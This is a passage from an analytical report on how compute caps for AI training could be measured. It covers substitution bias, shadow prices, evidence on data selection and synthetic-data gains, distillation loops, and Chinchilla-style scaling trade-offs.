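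*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the choices of AI developers to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute, the operations a laboratory uses for experiments. The data are wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 firm-year observations. The elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, which makes researchers and research compute strong substitutes.

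They then measured compute by the number of experiments a firm could run at close to full scale, instead of by raw operations, because experiments probably have to grow along with the models they inform. This changed the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that researchers can't replace full-scale experiments at all. The two estimates differ because the price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages as models grew.

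Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The estimate near zero comes from a regression that controls for training compute. Because research compute was set as a fixed fraction of training compute, the control already contains much of what the regression should explain. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

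Even a precise estimate from Whitfill and Wu would not apply here, because they study how compute and people combine to produce better algorithms, while the bias depends on how training compute combines with inputs such as data or inference to produce one capable model. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, for substitution between AI research tasks. That value does not apply either, and he takes it from a model of the whole economy. An analyst of compute caps can use the method from this literature but has to find the numbers elsewhere.

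### The shadow price of compute

A cap limits how much compute a developer can use but does not change the price of chips. Price-index methods require a price that changes, so the analyst uses the shadow price. This is the price at which the developer, without a cap, would choose to buy exactly the amount the cap allows.

In the budget-100 model, the shadow price of compute relative to other inputs is (X/C)^(1/σ). With X = 95, C = 5 and an elasticity σ of 1, it is 19. The developer would pay up to 19 for one more unit of compute that costs 1 on the market, so permission to use that unit is worth 18. The shadow price is 4.4 at an elasticity of 2 and 361 at an elasticity of 0.5. The harder compute is to replace, the more a capped developer would pay for another unit, and the stronger its motive to lobby for a higher cap or to cheat.

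With a price change in hand, an approximation from price theory gives the error of a fixed basket. Let s be compute's share of the budget and d the change in the natural logarithm of its relative price. The logarithm of the cost of the old basket rises by about s·d + ½·s(1−s)·d². The logarithm of the cost of staying equally well off, with substitution, rises by about s·d + ½·(1−σ)·s(1−s)·d². Subtracting one from the other leaves the error:

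error ≈ ½ × σ × s(1−s) × d²

We can check the formula against the beef and chicken example. The shopper spent half her money on beef, her elasticity was 1, and the price of beef doubled, so d = ln 2 = 0.693. The formula gives a bias of ½ × 1 × 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.060, or 6.0%. The exact figure is the logarithm of 1.50/1.414, which is 5.9%.

The approximation squares the price change, so doubling the change quadruples the error. Substitution bias in the CPI amounts to fractions of a point a year because relative prices mostly change by a few per cent a year. A cap could cause a far larger bias, because a tenfold cap raises the shadow price of compute 19-fold at once if the elasticity is 1. The approximation is inaccurate for a change that large, and puts the error in cost at a factor of 3.0 when the exact figure is 2.3.

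The formula gives an error in cost, whereas the bias is an error in FLOP. In the same example, the bias is a factor of 4.4, well above 2.3. The price comparison values the developer's whole budget at shadow prices and lets the old recipe spend all of it, so the old recipe does worse only because of its mix. The compute index also assumes that spending on X falls to 5, which makes the bias larger. The formula is therefore a guide to what drives the error and to small changes in cost, but it does not directly give the bias in OOM.

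### How to tell whether a cap binds

If a cap is higher than the amount of compute developers would choose anyway, the shadow price equals the market price and the cap causes no substitution. So an analyst has to establish that the cap binds before estimating the bias.

If the law let developers trade compute allowances, a positive price for an allowance would be the cleanest evidence that the cap binds, and it would also give the shadow price. Without trading, the analyst can look at the sizes of training runs. If the cap binds, they should bunch just below the limit after having spread well past it before the cap. Bunching alone isn't proof, because developers may also stay below a threshold to avoid paperwork, as they might under the EU's 10^25 FLOP rule.

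Spending is another test of whether the cap binds. If it does, developers close to the cap should shift their budgets towards data and inference when it takes effect, and developers far below it should not. The comparison is essential because, even without a cap, inference compute already substitutes for training compute in the strongest models (*Beyond Training*, 2026). An analyst who looked only at the rise in inference after the cap would attribute an existing trend to it.

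Economic models can also predict how much compute a developer would want. In Hao and Merrill's, a monopolist chooses the size of its AI model and the amount of training data to maximise profit. When data is the limiting factor, the best model size is roughly proportional to the data available and does not depend on the price of compute. Training compute then has a ceiling, and a cap above it doesn't bind, however cheap chips become. By a rough calculation, a cap of 10^24 FLOP is well below that ceiling. *The Economics of AI Training Data* mentions a limit of around 15 trillion tokens of public internet text. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model of 750 billion parameters, which would take about 7×10^25 FLOP to train, some seventy times the cap.

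When data is plentiful, their default assumption about demand allows profitable spending on training to grow by at most about 4.1× a year. They conclude that developers are overspending because training compute has been growing fivefold a year, but this compares growth in dollars with growth in operations. A dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending has grown by about 3.6× a year, within their limit. If that is right, developers have been expanding at a rate that profit could justify, and a fixed cap that binds in one year would bind harder in the next.

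### Substitution and quality change

A capped developer may get more out of 10^24 FLOP through substitution or through a change in quality. It is substitution if the developer could have done the same thing on the day before the cap with the same budget, and a change in quality if it has only become possible since. For example, having a strong model rewrite every document in the training set five times is substitution if the technique existed before the cap and the developer skipped it because buying more compute was cheaper. If a researcher invents a better filter a year after the cap, and it makes each token worth twice as much at no extra cost, that is a change in quality.

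Quality improvements can raise output beyond what substitution alone allows, but the gain depends on the elasticity. Suppose X becomes twice as effective in the budget-100 model, so 95 units do the work of 190. At an elasticity of 1, output rises from 21.8 to 30.8. A fivefold improvement would take it nearly back to 50, and larger improvements would take it past 50. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same doubling raises output only from 9.5 to 9.7, and no improvement in X can lift it above 10. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, which is also why Whitfill and Wu care whether their own estimate is above or below 1.

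If an invention instead lets 5 units of compute do the work of 10, output at an elasticity of 0.5 almost doubles, to 18.1. At an elasticity of 1, it makes no difference which input improves, since √(10×95) = √(5×190). So when compute is hard to replace, the regulator should worry much more about inventions that make compute more efficient than about better data.

As with consumer prices, gains from substitution and gains from quality change need different treatment. An analyst who knows the elasticity and the budget shares can forecast substitution before the cap takes effect, but can only measure quality change as it happens. The two are not fully separate, because a binding cap gives researchers a reason to look for inventions that would get round it.

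### Where the comparison with consumer prices breaks down

The corrected formulas for the CPI need prices and quantities from before and after a change, and neither exists for most of a model's inputs. Developers buy training data in separate markets that price it differently. Pre-training uses mostly public text, where volume matters, while post-training uses small, expensive curated sets. Cunningham and colleagues looked for spending figures and found very few estimates for data and none for the inference that laboratories use in their own research. They add that no existing price index suits AI research, since the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not. Without prices, an analyst can't calculate a Fisher or Törnqvist index of the inputs, but can instead measure compute-equivalent gains by training models with and without the better input.

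A cost-of-living index deliberately ignores rising incomes, but a regulator who worries about dangerous models also has to consider rising budgets. If the developer's budget doubles to 200 while compute stays at 5, output rises from 21.8 to 31.2 at an elasticity of 1. Output returns to its uncapped level of 50 once the budget reaches 505. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and a budget growing at that rate would reach 505 in about a year and a half. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would never return to 50, however large the budget. An analyst who counts gains from a larger budget as substitution will get the elasticity wrong. Budgets could also shrink, since laboratories depend largely on outside investment and a cap might deter some of it.

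Consumer theory also assumes that a household's satisfaction is a single quantity, but capability has many dimensions. Tadepalli separates the range of tasks an AI can do at all from its output per unit of compute on those tasks, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students can match one leading AI researcher. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from broad ones that matter to the economy. Heavier inference may help a lot with mathematics but very little with recalling obscure facts. Each ability therefore has its own bias, and a cap depends on the bias for the ability the regulator fears, which may be quite different from the average over a set of benchmarks.

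The choice of capability scale causes a subtler problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, notes that such an index depends on the spacing of the capability scale as well as on how it ranks models. Two scales can rank models the same way and still differ on how much better one model is than another. Measuring the bias in FLOP partly avoids this problem, because the analyst only has to find the reference-recipe model that performs equally well, and two models that tie on one scale also tie on any other that ranks them the same way. The spacing matters again when no reference model is that strong and the analyst has to extrapolate a trend line, as will usually be the case near the frontier.

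### When the bias reverses

So far the index has always been too low. It can also be too high if past efficiency gains depended on the scale of training.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, they estimate a 352× gain from the switch to early transformers. Rebalancing model size against training data gives another 3.7×. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gains they can reconstruct,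 measured on a log scale. Other improvements, such as better normalisation and activation functions, help by about the same factor at every size.

As a result, the estimated total gain since 2012 varies widely with scale. At around 10^15 FLOP they find about 76×, even after adding generous estimates for data and other things they did not test. At the 2023 budgets the estimate is about 3,360×, compared with 22,000× in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues translate the extremes into yearly rates of 1.5× for small runs and 2.5× at the frontier. If a regulator used 2.5× for three years while the capped developers were gaining 1.5×, the index would be 15.6 when the true multiplier was 3.4. This bias of −0.67 OOM would cancel the +0.64 from substitution in the budget-100 model at an elasticity of 1.

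That example almost certainly understates what capped developers could achieve. A run of 10^24 FLOP is small compared with today's largest, but it is nearly eighty times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find gains in the thousands. Developers under such a cap would keep the full benefit of the transformer. They would lose only inventions that help above 10^24 FLOP but not below it, and nobody knows how many there are. The extrapolation is also long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

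The estimate also depends on the reference recipe. The efficiency of the latest transformers appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Their one remaining advantage over ordinary transformers is an architecture that activates only part of the network for each token, which gives a constant 2× gain. A regulator who uses an old recipe can therefore record rapid progress that no current developer experiences, and should probably choose a recent one.

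The effect of a cap after several years depends on how research responds. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow the discovery of better algorithms, partly because an invention that would work well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case where capability is training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is capped at 5, raising algorithmic quality from 3 to 5 raises capability from 15 to 25, and further improvements in algorithms add nothing.

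But they also suggest that past inventions may favour large runs only because developers were scaling up and looked for whatever worked at scale. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have reason to seek methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. A developer whose final run shrinks from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP can also test a hundred times as many ideas at full scale with the same research compute, unless the law restricts experiments as well, as the Scher draft does. If a lack of full-scale experiments is holding research back, as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, progress on capped models could speed up, and the bias would turn positive again.

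## Estimating what better data and synthetic data are worth in training compute

A developer limited to small runs can try to improve its models by training on better text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training on a cookie notice takes as much compute as training on an equally long, clear explanation of photosynthesis. Replacing the notice with the explanation teaches the model more without changing the FLOP count.

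Most training text comes from web crawls. Developers extract the text from the pages and remove duplicates, because a model learns less from a second copy than from a new page. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, a model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5% on a set of benchmarks, and one trained on 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2%. Developers then filter what is left with a classifier, a small program that scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text, and keep only the top share. They also choose the mix, such as how much of the run goes to code, reference works or forum posts.

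Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, or questions and answers. Part of the benefit seems to be that a good rewrite packs more information into each token. When DatologyAI replaced the second pass over those 10 billion tokens with plain summaries, the score rose from 45.5% to 46.7%. Rewriting also brings the text closer to the way people use models. DatologyAI estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although adding more natural conversation to the training set gave only modest gains.

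### Reading a compute ratio off two curves

A cap counts FLOP, so an analyst has to convert benchmark points into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the conversion for improvements made after pre-training, and it works equally well for data. Train one model with compute C the old way and another with the same compute and the improvement. Then estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match the better score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For data, the procedure is:

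1. Fix an architecture and a reference dataset, and train models on it at several levels of compute, increasing model size and tokens together.
2. Train the same architecture on the new data at the same levels, with the same settings.
3. Fit a curve to each set of results.
4. Take the score of a model trained on the new data, find the compute at which the reference curve reaches that score, and divide.

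Suppose the reference curve gains 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the new data add 5 points at equal compute. The new data are then worth a 10^(5/8), or about 4.2×, increase in compute. If the reference curve gained only 6 points per tenfold increase, the same 5 points would be worth about 6.8×. The same improvement in score therefore converts to a larger compute multiplier on a test that responds weakly to compute.

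Some papers instead use the curves to estimate how little compute a model trained on the new data needs to reach the reference model's final score. Estimating substitution bias requires the opposite comparison, because the regulator wants to know how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new model. The two estimates agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

The upward reading can be badly wrong if model size stays fixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) fit the prediction error of a fixed-size model as B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens and E is the error that remains however much data is used. In an invented example with B = 1.5, β = 0.3 and D in billions, better data lower E from 2.00 to 1.95. The error falls by 0.05 at every D, but the better data are worth 1.3 times as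 many reference tokens at 10 billion tokens, 2.8 times as many at 1 trillion and 12 times as many at 10 trillion. At 100 trillion, no quantity of reference data would match them. A developer with more compute would also train a larger model, so the analyst should let model size grow along the curve.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares many training strategies on a fixed amount of data by fitting one reference curve and converting each strategy's error into the number of reference examples that would produce the same error. The ratio of two such numbers compares two strategies without fitting a new curve for either.

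### Filtered and selected text

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that a simple classifier chose training text better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to grade each document. They tested many sets of examples of good text for the classifier against benchmarks, and settled on Reddit answers that explain things in simple terms and a collection of instructions with responses. Their filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, became a standard comparison for later work.

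*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) reports the most careful measurement of compute-equivalent gains from data selection. The researchers trained more than 500 models with between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. Their selection method, BETR, ranks web documents by similarity to questions from the training portions of standard benchmarks and by default keeps the top 10% of tokens. Because prediction error alone does not always predict test scores, they fitted one curve from compute to error and another from error to benchmark accuracy. Using BETR was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 4.7 relative to unfiltered text and by 2.1 relative to DCLM-Baseline, which implies that the older DCLM-Baseline filter was worth about 2.2× over unfiltered text.

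The 2.1× gain could be just teaching to the test. To check, the Apple researchers selected text for 39 other benchmarks and tested on the original ten, and the models still matched or beat the baselines. That is some evidence of a general improvement, but the 2.1× figure comes from text chosen for the same benchmarks used in testing.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), from ByteDance and two American universities, gives a similar range. The researchers ran every candidate document through a small existing model and picked those that activated the same parts of it as the target test. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens from a pool of 150 billion. The average gain was 1.27× to 2.42×, depending on which of three other selection methods they compared theirs with.

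They also ran BETR themselves. It beat random selection by 3.9 points on average when aimed at one test at a time, but did 0.5 points worse when aimed at six tests at once. This is a weak replication, because their pool was smaller than Apple's and they combined the six selections crudely. Still, the 2.1× figure evidently depends on details of the method that another laboratory may not reproduce.

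### Rewritten text

Synthetic pre-training data began with large models writing textbooks and stories from scratch. According to *BeyondWeb*, Microsoft's Phi models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters, outperformed models up to ten times larger by training on such text. In 2024 Pratyush Maini, who later co-wrote *BeyondWeb*, and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method that has smaller models rewrite existing web pages. It made pre-training more than three times faster. Rewriting takes less compute than writing from scratch, and the facts come from the original page rather than the model's memory.

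Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to test synthetic data at several scales. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook-style text alone was clearly worse, and a mixture containing one-third textbook-style text beat web text only after about 20 billion tokens. The fitted curves matched the results well at 200 billion tokens, where the researchers checked them, but the projections extend to 8 trillion.

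DatologyAI reports the largest gains over a strong baseline, but it sells data curation, so these are a vendor's claims about its own product. It trained models of 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. For the models trained with synthetic data, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. After 23.2 billion tokens, the *BeyondWeb* model matched the final score of a model trained only on RedPajama, a gain of 7.7×. It needed 66.2 billion tokens to match a model that used Nvidia's synthetic data, a gain of 2.7×. DatologyAI made its synthetic data by rewriting selected, high-quality documents, so the 7.7× includes the value of selection.

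*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Hugging Face with published data and code, is the main 2026 successor. The team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half of them rewritten. Most of the many rewriting instructions they tried did no better than well-filtered web text. Rewriting pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers did help. Training on their best dataset gave an average score of 17.18 across twelve tests, compared with 13.77 for DCLM's filtered text. The team did not convert the difference into compute.

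| Experiment | Largest compared run (approximate FLOP) | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10^22 | Unfiltered web text | 4.7× |
| Same | 10^22 | DCLM-Baseline | 2.1× |
| *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* | 2×10^20 | Three other selection methods | 1.3–2.4× |
| Kang and colleagues | 10^21 | Unfiltered web text | 5–10× |
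| *BeyondWeb* (vendor) | 9×10^21 | RedPajama | 7.7× |
| Same (vendor) | 9×10^21 | Nvidia's synthetic data | 2.7× |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.5×10^20 | DCLM's filtered text | 3.4 points |

Where a paper does not give FLOP, the figure in the table is six times parameters times tokens.

### How the baseline, the test and the scale change the gain

The gains shrink as the baseline improves. Kang and colleagues compared rewriting with unfiltered web text, but Apple's researchers gained 4.7× over unfiltered text just by choosing documents. Filtering alone would therefore probably have produced some of the 5–10× gain. Nvidia's dataset shows the same pattern in the two other studies of synthetic data. It beat RedPajama by 4.5 points in DatologyAI's test, but scored slightly below DCLM's filtered text in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, 13.54 against 13.77.

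The estimated gain depends just as much on the choice of test. ByteDance's selection method added an average of 8.1 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, but only 1.4 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In the Hugging Face study, the table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points. That one test adds about 1.6 points to the twelve-test average, compared with a total gain of 2.8 points for the same rewriting model averaged over the four formats. The table format also lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from training text that looks like the benchmarks.

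ByteDance's figures also show that the estimated gain depends on how the curves are read. A model of 1.2 billion parameters scored 60.6% on HellaSwag when trained on text chosen for that test, and 51.6% when trained on random text. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on random text, with nineteen times the compute, scored 63.0%. On a straight line between the two random-text results, random text would need about 10× the compute to match the chosen text, yet the paper puts the gain on this test at 1.5–2.7×. A line through two points is crude, and the published figure may instead measure how much less compute the chosen text needs to match random text. For *BeyondWeb*, the straight-line estimate is closer to the published one. RedPajama's score rose by 3.1 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and at that slope it would need about 9× the compute to match the synthetic data, compared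 with the reported 7.7×.

None of these experiments went above about 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the Scher draft. Whether the gains last at larger scale is unclear:

- ByteDance's gain on HellaSwag was 9.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 8.4 at 7 billion.
- *BeyondWeb*'s lead over RedPajama stayed at about 7 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters.
- Kang and colleagues found that the advantage of a one-third share of textbook-style data seemed to shrink as models grew.

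*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested a related use of data, letting models look up passages from their training data while answering MMLU questions. On average across five model sizes, this helped as much as multiplying training compute by 4.86. The multiplier rose with model size at first but fell to 2.88 for the largest model, so applying the average to a run at the cap would probably overstate the gain.

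### What better data cost

Under a training cap, the resources used to improve data matter mainly if they include compute that the law counts. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format most training uses, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes at least 278,000 chip-hours. ByteDance's researchers used 192 chip-hours to score 150 billion tokens. Scoring the 24 trillion tokens in Apple's web pool at that rate would take about 31,000 chip-hours, or 11% of the run's minimum. BETR needs much less compute because it compares only 10 million documents directly and trains a light classifier to rank the rest.

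Finding a good filter or rewriting prompt also takes many small training runs. Kang and colleagues used a little over 100,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s. Even at an A100's full speed, that is about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of one run at the cap. Each of their models was well below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts in the Scher draft. A compute limit does little to slow this kind of research, so the draft depends on its separate restrictions on research into training methods.

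The compute needed for rewriting depends mostly on the size of the model that does it. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP trains a model of 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. If a third of that text is synthetic, the developer needs about 600 billion rewritten tokens. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion with a model of 1.7 billion parameters in 14,700 H100-hours. At that rate, 600 billion would take 18,000 hours, or about 6.5% of the training run's compute. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a model of 70 billion parameters and took about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens. At REWIRE's rate, the rewriting would take nearly twice as much compute as the training.

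A developer can't gain much extra capability just by paying for a larger rewriting model, which limits how far money can replace compute in this way. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using a rewriting model larger than about 1 billion parameters, and their 27-billion-parameter model produced slightly worse training data than their 1-billion-parameter model. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

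### Distillation and Ord's loop

Training a model on another model's outputs, called distillation, can bring in compute from outside the recorded run, because the teacher may have learned from far more text than the student sees. DatologyAI found that a model trained on 10 billion web tokens plus 10 billion tokens of machine-written continuations matched one trained on 20 billion real tokens. But DatologyAI also noted that the model that wrote the continuations had itself trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge of its own.

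A regulator could prohibit capped developers from using teachers trained above the cap, but they could still rewrite web text with a permitted model. A model of 8 billion parameters trained on all 15 trillion tokens of public web text would take about 7×10^23 FLOP, still below the cap. Textbook-style generation depends more on what the teacher knows, so a strong teacher could help much more with it. Many models above the cap already have public weights, so capped developers would have access to such teachers for years. The gain from those teachers should fade as capped models catch up with them.

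That limit would disappear if models could keep producing better teachers. Toby Ord describes how this might work in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A developer lets a model reason at length, or has it make many attempts and keeps the best, to get better answers than the model usually gives. The developer then trains a new model to give the improved answers directly, and repeats the process with that model. Most of the compute goes into inference, which the index does not record.

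The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. It searched many moves ahead by calling its network thousands of times, trained the network to predict the results of the search, then searched again with the improved network. Within 72 hours, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, which is roughly the level of a human professional. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739.

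Every game of Go has a clear winner, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. Mathematics and programming have similar signals, since software can check a proof or run code. For essays or strategic advice, the developer would have to rely on another model's judgement. Ord doubts that the process will carry over easily, since it might stall quickly, need larger models at each step, or take years of engineering.

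The evidence from 2026 is circumstantial. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that developers have been choosing smaller models, trained on more text, than would minimise training compute. The cost of reaching a given score on a composite of benchmarks has also fallen by a median of 73× a year, although other averaging methods give 27× and 32,000×. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data, but companies also want small, cheap models for their customers. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, but that public data cannot show whether anyone is running it.

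The rewriting experiments give some reason to doubt Ord's process. It depends on better teachers producing better training data, but in those experiments the data stopped improving once the teacher reached between 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the experiments tested restatements of web pages, and the process looks most plausible for long solutions to hard problems. Kang and colleagues studied only a single round of training on synthetic data, so their results can't show what happens over many rounds.

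### Scarce text and lost diversity

A cap makes real text less scarce for the developers it binds. A run of 10^24 FLOP suits about 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated 15 trillion tokens of public web text. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 18 trillion tokens, more than the public web contains. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes runs limited by compute from runs limited by data or by model size. When data is the limit, more passes over the same text bring diminishing returns. On these figures, the cap would move leading developers from a shortage of text to a shortage of compute, so they could be much more selective about the text they train on.

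Developers training at the cap may not want to filter their data strictly. Based on Apple's experiments, the best filter keeps the top 3% of text at 10^20 FLOP and the top 30% at 10^23, because larger models benefit from more variety. If that trend continued, a run at the cap would do best with about two-thirds of the pool, and a run of about 4×10^24 would use all of it. The trend is extrapolated from runs of at most 10^22 and concerns one family of filters, but it suggests that strict filtering will be worth less at the cap than in small experiments. Text on specialised subjects may still be scarce, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* notes that synthetic text cannot fully replace real data on rare cases and new fields.

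Rewriting also reduces variety. In the Hugging Face study, models trained on a mixture scored higher than models trained only on synthetic text in all four formats, by as much as two points for tutorials. One rewriting model began 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems with the same word. It followed instructions more closely than another model that produced 1,897 different openings, but the second model's messier output made better training data. Model collapse is the long-run version of this problem, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it after one round of rewriting, but found similar effects with textbook-style text.

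The best share of synthetic text is also unsettled. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30%, judged by prediction error on varied text, while Niklaus and colleagues found the highest benchmark scores at 60–80%. A regulator who limited the synthetic share would therefore not know what limit would constrain developers.

### Why counting tokens gives the wrong answer

An index that measured data by counting tokens would have quality bias, like a price index that records a computer's price but ignores its speed. In DatologyAI's experiment, training on 23.2 billion tokens of one mixture produced the same score as training on 180 billion of another, yet the index would treat the second dataset as nearly eight times as large an input.

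Weighting tokens by quality is hard because a token's value depends on the data it is mixed with. Rewritten text gave no speed-up on its own but a large one when mixed with web text. Hedonic regression works for computers because buyers put a fairly stable value on each extra feature. *The Economics of AI Training Data* also finds no agreed unit for pricing data, and buyers cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, at which point they could copy it. Inspectors under the Scher draft would see the data, but reading it would not tell them how much a model learns from it. They would have to train small models on a sample of it and on reference text, and compare the learning curves.

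### A figure for data

The estimate of the bias should exclude the largest gains in the table, because they compare good data with poor data. Leading developers were filtering their text well before 2025, and *BeyondWeb* reports that the makers of GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 already use rewriting or report gains from it. The analyst needs the extra gain a capped developer could get over a recipe that already includes these methods. The best guides to that gain are the 2.1× from Apple, the 1.3–2.4× from ByteDance and the vendor's 2.7×.

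Each of these estimates is probably too high for a run at the cap. The selection methods targeted the tests that measured them, the experiments were small, and larger rewriting models bring little further benefit. But a developer that could no longer buy compute would put far more effort into data than these researchers did, and Ord's process could add gains that none of the experiments measured. A reasonable central figure is 2×, or 0.3 OOM, with a range from 1.2× to 4×, or about 0.1 to 0.6 OOM. Like many of the Boskin Commission's quality estimates, it extrapolates from a few good studies. It also overlaps with gains from other inputs, so adding it to them would count some gains twice.

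## Estimating the gain from model size, training length and number format

After choosing its training text, a developer still has to decide how large a model to train on it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to run the model and about four to find how each parameter should change. So 10^24 FLOP can train a model of 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion.

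### The Chinchilla rule and its correction

Until 2022 most developers trained large models on little text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The scaling law of the time favoured this approach. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the law was biased towards large models trained briefly because researchers had extrapolated it from the early stages of many runs that had not yet converged.

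Google DeepMind (2022) then reported that the large models of the day were far too big for their compute. With the FLOP it had used to train Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, it could have trained a better model a quarter of the size on four times the text. Its researchers trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule.

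The rule comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which one part of the prediction error, or loss, shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For a given FLOP budget, the best split between model size and training text is the one where shifting a little compute either way no longer lowers the total loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that DeepMind's published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale instead of 20, in conflict with DeepMind's own model and its two other methods. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again, which gave about 20. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the original fit had gone wrong because the software averaged the errors instead of summing them and so stopped too early.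 Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had increased the error.

At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated optimum is 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. The optimum also depends on data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. A developer under a compute cap that improves its data should therefore also train a slightly larger model.

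### Why developers train past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with the model's size. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) works out how large a model a developer should train, and for how long, if it expects users to send and receive 5 trillion tokens over the model's life. All three models in the table reach the same loss.

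| | Least training compute | Least training plus inference compute | Least total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion | 12.1 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 2.8×10^23 | 3.2×10^23 | 6.2×10^23 |
| Inference FLOP | 3.0×10^23 | 1.6×10^23 | 0.9×10^23 |

The middle model takes 15% more training compute than the first and 45% less inference compute. The total dollar cost is lowest at a much higher ratio, about 1,400 tokens per parameter, because Sardana and colleagues assume that a chip uses about 1% of its capacity when generating text and 50% when training. That option takes 2.2 times the training compute of the first model and cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

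These figures use DeepMind's original coefficients. With the corrected coefficients, shrinking a model increases the compute needed to reach the same loss by more. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated the trade-off and found that a model with half the optimal number of parameters needs 2.5 times the tokens and 26% more compute, and that one with a fifth of the optimal number needs 15 times the compute.

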